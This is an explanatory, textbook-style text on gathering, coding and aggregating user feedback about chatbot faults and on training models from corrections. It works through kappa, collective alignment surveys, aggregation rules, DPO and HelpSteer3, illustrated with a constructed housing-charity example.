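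Leading questions produce comments that are specific but unreliable. "Did the chatbot get the deadline wrong?" encourages people to say yes, so it is better to ask "What, if anything, was wrong?", which also lets them report other faults. Barker and colleagues recommend recording how the developer asked for feedback, partly so that others can spot leading questions later. An AI-drafted report could also make feedback unreliable if a busy caseworker accepts its explanation. One sign of this is that people who have never met describe a fault in the same words. The charity can check by having some caseworkers write their own account before they see the draft.

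A correction that fixes one thing can break another, as replacing 28 with 14 would have done. Developers can catch such over-broad corrections most easily by running the similar case from the record after every change. Reporters can also mark passages that should stay as they are. One FeedbackGPT user said that marking good and bad parts gave them confidence that the model would leave the good parts alone.

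Some reports present personal taste as error. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model filtered out about half of the real complaints for this reason, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. A report may be a matter of taste if the reporter can't point to a rule or a consequence and colleagues don't share the objection. A "preference" option lets reporters say openly that their objection is a matter of taste. Complaints about tone aren't always matters of taste, though, because a curt answer could stop a frightened tenant from asking for help.

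Fatigue is harder to measure, and neither *Feedback by Design* nor the extraction studies followed the same reporters over months. After a session of about an hour, nine of the 20 FeedbackGPT users felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. In a charity, the signs of fatigue would be shorter comments, blank optional fields and the same severity on every record. The simplest remedy is to ask for a full record only for the first report of a fault. Later reports can link to that record and add whatever differs, so four tenants with the same wrong deadline would need one full record and three short ones.

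## Sorting reports and combining those that conflict

A caseworker who has read all four reports of the same wrong deadline can easily link them. A developer with 9,000 reports from hundreds of deployers needs a procedure, because people describe the same fault in different ways and use the same words for different faults. "It got my notice wrong" could refer to the deadline, the kind of notice or the landlord's name. Social scientists have the same difficulty with interviews and survey answers, and they deal with it by qualitative coding, in which they define a set of categories, or codes, and give each piece of text the codes that fit it.

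### From comments to countable faults

Sorting starts with someone reading a random sample of reports, noting what went wrong in each and grouping the notes into draft categories. A sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given fault that appears in 2% of reports. It will miss many rarer faults, so the list also needs an "other" category, whose reports someone rereads from time to time.

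A useful category describes behaviour that the developer could change. For example, "names a deadline without establishing the tenancy" is more useful than "eviction", which is only a topic. Each entry in the codebook, the written list of categories, needs a definition, an example that fits and a near miss. In the invented charity example, a near miss would be an answer that establishes the tenancy correctly but counts the 14 days from the wrong date. One report can belong to several categories.

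Two people then code the same fresh sample without seeing each other's work. The share of reports on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had used the code at random, but as often as they actually did.

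Suppose two caseworkers, Ana and Ben, check 100 reports for the wrong-deadline code. Both apply it to 20 reports and neither applies it to 65, while Ana alone applies it to 10 and Ben alone to 5. They agree on 85 reports, so pₒ is 0.85. Ana used the code for 30% of reports and Ben for 25%, so pₑ is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) applies the convention that values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial agreement and higher ones almost perfect.

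Kappa can be very low for a rare fault even when raw agreement is high. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case with raw agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.20, and recommends reading several measures together because uneven categories can push kappa down. But a low kappa can also reflect real disagreement about which reports contain the fault. Suppose Ana finds a rare fault in four of 100 reports and Ben finds it in five, with only one report on both lists. Their totals are similar and they agree on 93 reports, but kappa is 0.19 because they mostly found the fault in different reports.

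It is best to compute kappa for each code separately. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), a study of learners' opinions of AI feedback on their writing, illustrates the whole procedure. The researchers read ten responses, drafted categories with some help from ChatGPT and fixed the codebook at 14 codes. The coders agreed on 95.2% of 602 decisions, but kappa for individual codes ranged from 0.449 to 1.00, so at least one code was weak despite the high overall agreement. They settled their disagreements only after computing these values, which matters because kappa computed afterwards would have measured how well they could compromise.

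A low kappa often means that a category is poorly defined, and the way to fix this is to read the disputed reports and rewrite the definition. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, describes human agreement as a way to find and fix poorly defined categories. The coders then need to test the new definition on new reports, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones.

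### Letting a language model code the rest

One person would need 300 hours to sort 9,000 reports at two minutes each. A language model can do most of this work if it receives the codebook and one report at a time. Asking it to quote the words that support each code makes its choices easier to check. Its explanations are less trustworthy, and *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* treats them as material for review that may not describe how the model reached its answer.

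Having several models classify the same reports shows which ones are hard to classify. For *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded 756 student responses and chose identical sets of codes for 58.9% of them. A fourth model settled the rest by applying the codebook, regardless of which codes the majority had chosen. The paper stresses that agreement between models shows the coding is reliable but not that it is valid, since models can misread a response in the same way.

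People can also share a misreading. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply a 72-item codebook to about 2,500 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. They measured overlap between two sets of codes as the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between people and models, which would normally count against the models.

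An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For some codes, the researcher rejected a reading that the human coders shared. The same researcher made all 855 judgements, so a different expert might have ranked the coders differently. The blind comparison is still worth copying, because a reviewer who knows that a label came from a machine may be too quick to reject or accept it.

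The choice of model also affects the counts. In the same study, GPT-4o assigned 27% of the codes that people had assigned, while Claude Opus 4.8 assigned 50%. A developer that switched models halfway through the year could therefore record a fault more often even if it had not become more common.

An audit can correct for such errors if it covers the reports the model left unmarked as well as those it marked. Suppose the model applies the wrong-deadline code to 600 of 9,000 reports. Caseworkers check 100 of the 600 and find that 80 were correctly marked, which suggests about 480 in all. They also check 200 of the other 8,400 and find four that the model missed. At that rate, the model missed about 168 reports, which brings the estimated total to about 650. The number missed is very uncertain, since four cases in 200 are compatible with anything from about 50 to 420 missed reports. Caseworkers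 should therefore spend most of their audit time on the unmarked reports.

### Why raw counts mislead

Even a perfect count of reports is a poor guide to the number of faults, because reporting habits differ between deployers. Suppose deployer A sends 900 reports from 1,000,000 conversations, and deployer B sends 30 from 5,000. Suppose also that audits show A's users report one fault in ten and B's users report one in twenty.

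| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 900 | 30 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of faults reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Estimated faults | 9,000 | 600 |
| Estimated fault rate | 0.9% | 12% |

A sends 30 times as many reports, but the model fails B's users about 13 times as often. The general formula is

fault rate = (reports × v) / (conversations × r)

where v is the share of reports that describe a real fault and r is the share of faults that people report. The table assumes that v is 1 and that nobody reports the same fault twice. If a fifth of A's reports were mistaken, its fault rate would fall to 0.72%.

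Neither column is enough to decide what to fix first. A still has 15 times as many faulty conversations, so if the faults are equally severe, they do more total harm there. But B's users can hardly rely on the service, and the cause may be specific to them, such as a language the model handles badly.

To estimate r, caseworkers check a random sample of conversations, reported or not, and count how many of the faults they find had been reported. The sample has to be large. An audit of 500 of B's conversations might find 60 with faults, and finding that many at A would mean checking about 6,700. If users had reported three of B's 60, the estimate of r would be 5%, but with so few reports the true value could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. B's fault rate, calculated from r, could then be anywhere from 4% to nearly 60%. The same audit also measures the fault rate directly, at 12%, with a plausible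 range of 9% to 15%. This direct estimate is clearly better for the month of the audit, but r is useful for the months between audits, provided that people's reporting habits don't change.

Reporting rates also differ between faults, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. If they report one curt reply in three and one wrong deadline in 100, then 90 complaints about tone represent 270 faults, and ten complaints about deadlines represent 1,000. The correction therefore needs a separate r for each important fault. It also can't account for deployers the developer never asked.

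### When reports conflict

Some reports will ask for opposite changes. Some of these conflicts are only apparent. In the constructed example, 14 days is right for one kind of tenancy and 28 days for another, so a developer that averaged them would get 21 days, which is wrong for both.

Real conflicts call for different responses depending on what people disagree about. The examples here are all constructed.

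| What the conflict is about | Example | How to settle it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | One adviser says the type A deadline is 14 days, another says 21 | Look up the current rule | New default if the model is wrong, no change if the reporter is |
| Local needs | The charity wants short, plain answers, and a law firm wants every rule cited | Check that each can have its way without harming the other's users | Deployer setting |
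| Values | Tenants' groups want the chatbot to encourage people to fight evictions, and landlords' groups want it to stay neutral | Consult the people affected and combine their views by a rule chosen beforehand | New default if support is broad enough, a deployer setting within limits, or no change |

Disagreements about values often involve questions of fact. For example, how strongly it is reasonable to encourage tenants to fight an eviction depends partly on how many of those who fight win, and how much worse off those who lose are for having tried. It makes sense to establish these facts before asking anyone to vote.

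A setting that the deployer controls can resolve conflicting reports only if the deployer also acts in its users' interests, which a letting agency may not do. Some behaviour therefore has to stay outside the deployer's control.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one way to draw that line. The Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, contains a fairly small number of hard rules, which users and businesses building on the models cannot override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. Defaults for tone and style can shift with the context, but those for truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, so that any change is visible. A developer using this approach could accept a local request about tone with little discussion and reserve its slowest and most careful procedure for proposals to change a hard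 rule.

Three public exercises have tried to combine judgements about how a model should behave. All of them recruited members of the public and asked about chatbots in general. A developer could use their methods with deployers and affected communities, but their results are not evidence of how those groups would answer.

### Statements and votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by race, which the survey company could not track. The researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data.

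Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, which reduced duplicates. The researchers started with 21 statements of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed statements that were repeated, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. For instance, they counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a written principle can't give a model the means to report anything.

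Polis sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted, and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and Π means multiplying these probabilities over all the groups. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.76. If everyone in the large group agrees and nobody in the small one does, the score is 0. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 90% in every group gives 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, so a cut-off from one exercise can't simply be reused in another with a different number of groups.

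Huang and colleagues kept the statements with a score of about 0.723 or more. They chose this cutoff only so that the public list would have 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing list of principles. They then merged duplicates and reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public list were also in Anthropic's, but the public list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

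The researchers used each list to train a model by Constitutional AI, a method that bases training feedback on written principles, and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally in tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public list and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. In a test of whether answers rely on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the model trained on the public's list was less biased in all nine categories. The raters' scores for harm differed by a barely significant amount, but the paper labels that score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

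Public input changed the model without any measurable loss of ability, but the researchers had no direct way to test whether the model follows the public's principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles, although they thought such trade-offs need much more human input.

### Rankings compared with a written policy

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares public opinion with rules OpenAI had already written. OpenAI surveyed just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All were able to read English, but they were allowed to write in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking.

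The company had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and they agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model had learned from human preferences, so its rankings could match the public's views more closely than the written rules do.

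The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but the second method is limited by how many responses a researcher can read.

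After internal review, OpenAI adopted a clarification that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party. The wording appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which the company rejected because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. The company had already said it intended to allow this, but it deferred the change until it had better safeguards. The October version still barred both tailored political content and erotica.

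The adopted change mainly clarified an existing permission, while proposals to relax a restriction were not adopted, at least at that stage. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not see the final wording and that they judged answers one at a time, without weighing principles against each other. It also focused on preferences that most participants shared, which is a sensible place to start but leaves out the conflicts that are hardest to settle.

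### Criteria rated from −10 to 10

Rankings don't show why people prefer an answer, so the same survey, reported in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also asked about criteria. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

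The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and for this prompt it leaves out the one about Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

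In the full version, an answer's score depends on the criteria it satisfies. Each one contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it, and the total is then divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. Lone voices therefore count for quite a lot. The formula is much less kind to disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the mean is 0 and the criterion has no effect, just as if nobody had cared.

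To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. The full and core versions performed almost identically. This doesn't show that dropping minorities' criteria is harmless, because a test of agreement with the average participant is bound to be insensitive to what minorities lose.

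### How averaging can override a minority

In a constructed consultation, the housing charity asks 100 tenants to rate three changes to its chatbot from −10 to 10. Ten of them have fled a violent partner. The charity could combine the ratings in four ways:

- The mean: adopt the change if the average rating is above 0.
- Majority approval: adopt it if more than half of all tenants rate it above 0.
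- Approval within every group: adopt it if more than half of each group does.
- A severity floor: reject it if any group's average is −8 or lower, and otherwise go by the mean.

| Proposed change | The other 90 tenants | The ten who fled violence | Mean | Majority approval | Approval within every group | Severity floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the tenant's current address at the start | +3 each | −10 each | +1.7, adopt | 90%, adopt | 100% and 0%, reject | Reject |
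| Use the tenant's first name | +2 each | −1 each | +1.7, adopt | 90%, adopt | 100% and 0%, reject | Adopt |
| End every eviction answer with a refuge's phone number | −1 each | +10 each | +0.1, adopt | 10%, reject | 0% and 100%, reject | Adopt |

The address and the first name have the same mean score, although the address could help a violent partner find somebody and the first name is a small irritation. Averaging has let a small convenience for 90 people outweigh a grave danger to ten. Majority approval is no better, because a vote ignores how strong each preference is. It also rejects the refuge's number, which for most tenants is one extra line of text.

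Requiring approval within every group stops the charity from asking for addresses. But it also lets any group veto any change, however mild its objection, so it blocks the first names and the refuge's number too. Few changes would pass if there were many groups. The severity floor gives the most sensible result in all three cases, though only because the numbers were chosen to illustrate its purpose.

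Both rules protect the ten tenants only if the charity knows that they form a group. Polis groups people by their voting patterns, and these tenants may vote like everyone else on most subjects. If they were split evenly between two opinion groups of 50, 90% of each group would approve of asking for addresses. The group-aware consensus would be 0.81, well above the cut-off in *Collective Constitutional AI*. To protect people with a lot at stake, a developer has to define groups by how a change would affect them, and invite enough of these people to draw conclusions from their answers.

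A severity floor also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Once a group learns that an average of −8 blocks a proposal, it can get its way by rating everything it dislikes at −10. Exaggerating is harder if the floor is based on documented consequences, such as losing a home or being found by an abuser, instead of ratings. The same test needs to apply to leaving things as they are. If the current chatbot is already causing tenants to miss eviction deadlines, blocking every change that somebody opposes, out of caution, would let that harm continue.

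### Who has the final say

In all of these exercises, the organisers made decisions that shaped the outcome. Huang and colleagues moderated the statements, chose the cut-off and reworded the results. OpenAI wrote the prompts, supplied the answers that people ranked, drafted the proposals and decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the provider, not the surveyed public, keeps the final authority. On this view, a consultation gives a developer legitimacy without reducing its control, because it can adopt what it already wanted and call the rest impractical. The outcome of OpenAI's survey does little to counter this suspicion.

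OpenAI's main reply is that participants could not see everything that matters. Someone who reads one persuasive message may find nothing wrong with it, while the danger comes from producing millions, each aimed at a different person. The company also has to judge whether a model can reliably work out what a user intends. Publishing the Model Spec lets outsiders see and debate the rules, and OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version. People who dislike a default rule can choose something else. A developer also has legal duties that it can't hand over to a panel of volunteers.

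This is a good argument for letting a developer refuse a popular but dangerous change, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide alone what counts as dangerous or what participants meant. OpenAI published its data and explained its refusals, which makes its decisions easier to challenge. A developer could go further by announcing in advance which questions participants will decide and which they will only advise on, showing them the final wording before adopting it, and letting an outside panel hear appeals.

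Deployers have less at stake than their users when their reports conflict. A charity whose view is not adopted can usually still change its own prompt, but its tenants can change neither the prompt nor the model.

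## Training on corrections and demonstrations

Once a fault has a complete feedback record, the deployer can change its instructions to the model and the developer can change the model's weights. It is usually best to start with the instructions, because the deployer can try a new one on the reported question straight away and delete it if it makes things worse. Changing the weights takes training data, computing time and a new round of testing, so users may not see any difference for weeks.

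A new instruction works best when the model can already give a good answer but doesn't by default, or when it lacks a fact that fits into a few lines. In the constructed charity example, more information wouldn't help, because the leaflet with both deadlines is already in the prompt. An instruction helps much less when the model lacks a skill, such as writing fluent Somali. After 50 faults, the charity might also have 50 extra rules, which the model has to process with every question and some of which may conflict. Because an instruction helps only one deployment, a fault that appears at many deployers with quite different instructions is a good candidate for retraining.

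### Rewriting a prompt from comments

People usually improve prompts by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this with a language model that reads explanations of what went wrong and proposes new instructions. The weights stay fixed. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, example questions, a way to score the answers and, where possible, written explanations of the scores. The program then repeats these steps:

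1. Pick one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few questions, and collect its answers, scores and explanations.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which looks for the instructions behind each failure and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the same questions again, and discard the revised prompt unless the score improves.
5. Score a surviving prompt on a second set of questions, whose contents the rewriting model never sees.

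At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

Always revising the current best prompt tends to stop producing improvements. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It then picks one of these to revise at random, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. For the charity, GEPA could keep both a prompt that is best at deadlines and another that is best at letters, and draw on both for later prompts. On four tasks, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

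The method also compares well with training. Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9, while a standard form of reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task on average, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, at 38% to GEPA's 32%, perhaps because clearer instructions can't make up for weaker mathematical ability.

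These results come from feedback that software produced, such as lists of failed criteria. Agrawal and colleagues point out that explanations from human graders, which a deployer would have, could serve the same purpose. Prompts written for one model can also help another. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points without any changes, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A charity could therefore hope to keep much of the benefit when its developer releases a new version, and could share its prompt with other housing services.

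But small additions to a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking text that lowers the score. Adding a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the result. A deployer that adds one line to its prompt should therefore run its old test questions as well as the new one.

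### Fine-tuning on the corrected answer

The simplest way to put a correction into the weights is to treat it as an example answer. For a prompt x and a corrected answer y⁺, supervised fine-tuning minimises

−log π(y⁺ | x)

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole corrected answer. This loss is a sum over the answer's words (strictly, its tokens). A word that the model already considers 95% likely adds only 0.05, and one it considers 5% likely adds 3.0. Training therefore concentrates on the words the model would not have written itself, which include most of what the caseworker changed.

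Fine-tuning on the correction doesn't use the original answer, so the model gets no signal that "28 days" was wrong. The model also learns to imitate everything in the correction. If a caseworker in a hurry fixes the deadline but leaves a misleading sentence below it, the model learns to produce that sentence too.

### Pairing the correction with the original

A developer that has both versions can use them as a preference pair. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the following loss, where y⁻ is the original answer:

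loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

- π is the model in training, and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before this training. Each ratio gives the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer.
- The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has shifted the model from the original answer towards the correction.
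- β sets how strongly the loss responds to that shift. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.
- σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry formula. It turns the result into a predicted probability that a person prefers the correction, and −log penalises the model when that probability is low.

The loss comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model for that goal satisfies

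r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels and the expression inside σ remains. This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. The reference model also takes over the job of the penalty for drifting, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

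At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. To raise the prediction to 90%, training has to multiply the odds of the correction over the original by 9^(1/β), which is 81 if β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. The second figure is less drastic than it sounds, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, but a small β still allows the model to move much further from its frozen copy.

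One advantage of DPO for corrections is that training acts only on the text from the first change onwards. Any opening words that the two answers share are equally likely in both, so they cancel. If the correction is a complete rewrite, training acts on the whole answer. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while the correction becomes less likely, as long as the original becomes less likely faster. Developers often add the fine-tuning loss from the previous section to prevent this.

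### Learning from users' edits

People who use a model to draft emails or code routinely correct its answers for their own purposes, without pay. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit provides three training signals. The edited text is a demonstration, the original and edited versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

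If users only partly improve the answers, fine-tuning on their edits provably leaves an error that more data can't remove. DPO doesn't leave this error, but its data have to cover the range of answers the model might give. Both results assume that people are more likely to turn a worse answer into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is.

To test the theory, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, acted as the user and edited each draft to suit hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief". Some simulated users applied every preference in each edit, while others applied only a random selection. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for users who applied every preference. The table shows how much these users edited, as a proportion of the draft's length, so lower is better.

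| Training | Summaries: thorough edits | Summaries: partial edits | Emails: thorough edits | Emails: partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

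For summaries, fine-tuning nearly halved the editing when the training edits were thorough and barely helped when they were partial, as the theory predicts. In one case, DPO alone left more to edit than no training did. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. Combining the losses worked far better on summaries, but it brought almost no gain on emails with partial edits. The method in the last row uses the edits made during the test to find which trained model needs the least correction. It was always close to the best method but never beat it.

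No human edited anything in this experiment, and Misra and colleagues suggest a human study as the next step. They also left out the third signal, the amount of editing, because it was hard to implement. That signal would suit the charity badly. Changing 28 to 14 edits one word, while softening a greeting might change ten, so training a model to minimise editing would give the greeting more weight than the number.

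### Letting a model write the correction

Many reporters will explain what is wrong but won't write a better answer. A model can write it for them, and the developer can then train on the result. In an early version of this approach, in 2022 and 2023, Scheurer and colleagues used four steps:

1. A person comments on the model's summary of a post.
2. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions.
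3. The same model judges whether each version follows the comment, and the researchers keep the one it rates highest.
4. They fine-tune a model on the post and the chosen version, without the comment.

With up to 5,000 comments, the model trained using comments did at least as well as one fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and it kept improving as the number of comments grew. But only the largest models could follow comments, though models have improved a great deal since then. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest version did so 8.2% of the time.

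The third step, choosing a version, worked poorly. Human evaluators preferred the chosen version to a random one only 56% of the time. They preferred the longest version 65% of the time, though choosing by length would hardly work for other tasks. In 2022 the researchers had picked the version whose wording was most similar to the comment, which worked when they wrote the comments themselves. With comments from many annotators, this method was no better than chance.

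In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use comments from ordinary conversations as feedback. They used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, and it labelled 26.5% of them as attempts to improve an answer by adding feedback or detail. After the fifth message in a conversation, the share was 83%. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using these messages, paired each rewrite with the original, and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO. They also gave it a short summary of each user's preferences, based on that user's earlier conversations.

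To isolate the effect of the users' messages, they trained another copy on rewrites made without those messages. The first column shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred each trained model's answers to the ones ChatGPT originally gave the same users. The other two columns show results on standard benchmarks, which a model also scored.

| Model | Overall preference on real conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
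| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the gain came from the rewriting itself. The users' messages added 5.7 points on real conversations and about one point or less on the benchmarks. In a small human study, ten participants preferred the fully trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they did not judge the version trained without users' messages.

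The messages may also have matched the answers poorly, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. Many users' complaints were therefore about text that had been removed. A developer using its own deployers' records wouldn't have this problem.

Filtering mattered most. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. With filtering, training improved results by 23 points on real conversations and 18 on the benchmarks, compared with only about 3 points without it. But a reward model that lacks information about the 14-day rule might well score the confident 28-day answer above the correction, and the filter would then discard the correction. For deployers' reports, somebody who knows the subject should check at least a sample of the discarded rewrites.

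Training on conversations with 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users, which supports collecting a few reports from each of many deployers rather than many reports from a few.

In a separate test, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not compare these with unguided rewrites this time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from pointing to the step.

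### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 is the largest public collection of comments and corrections described here. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators to produce it. For each answer, the researchers kept the three comments that agreed most about how helpful it was and passed them to the editors. The collection has comments on 81,642 answers but edits of only 14,461. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew on the same prompts to collect more than 40,000 pairwise preferences, each with a one- or two-sentence justification.

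The researchers trained a feedback model to comment on answers and an edit model to revise them, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B, instead of training a chatbot directly on the edits. Before the user sees anything, a third model writes a draft, the feedback model criticises it, and the edit model revises it.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Human edits keep most of the original words, so the model could get most words right by copying. Some early edits had ignored the comments, and annotators later redid them. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer good edits to these bad ones and to unchanged answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

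The next table shows what each part contributes when Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B writes the drafts. AlpacaEval has mostly easy prompts, and Arena Hard has the most difficult ones.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with comments, fine-tuning only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edited with comments, plus reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

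Comments seem to help on hard prompts but not on easy ones, where the model could apparently improve its answers without being told how. The margins on Arena Hard are small relative to the uncertainty in each score, which is about 1.5 points either way. Using more computing raised the score further, to 91.0 with eight drafts and about 16 useful comments on each, and to 92.7 when a better model chose the final answer. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts gave 88.5.

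Human annotators compared this full system with the plain model on 44 usable prompts. They rated the full system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on the rest. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

The model can also be trained on the improved answers, so that it produces similar ones without the extra steps. Fine-tuning Nemotron on them raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose much more, from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was also learning to imitate Nemotron, a stronger model.

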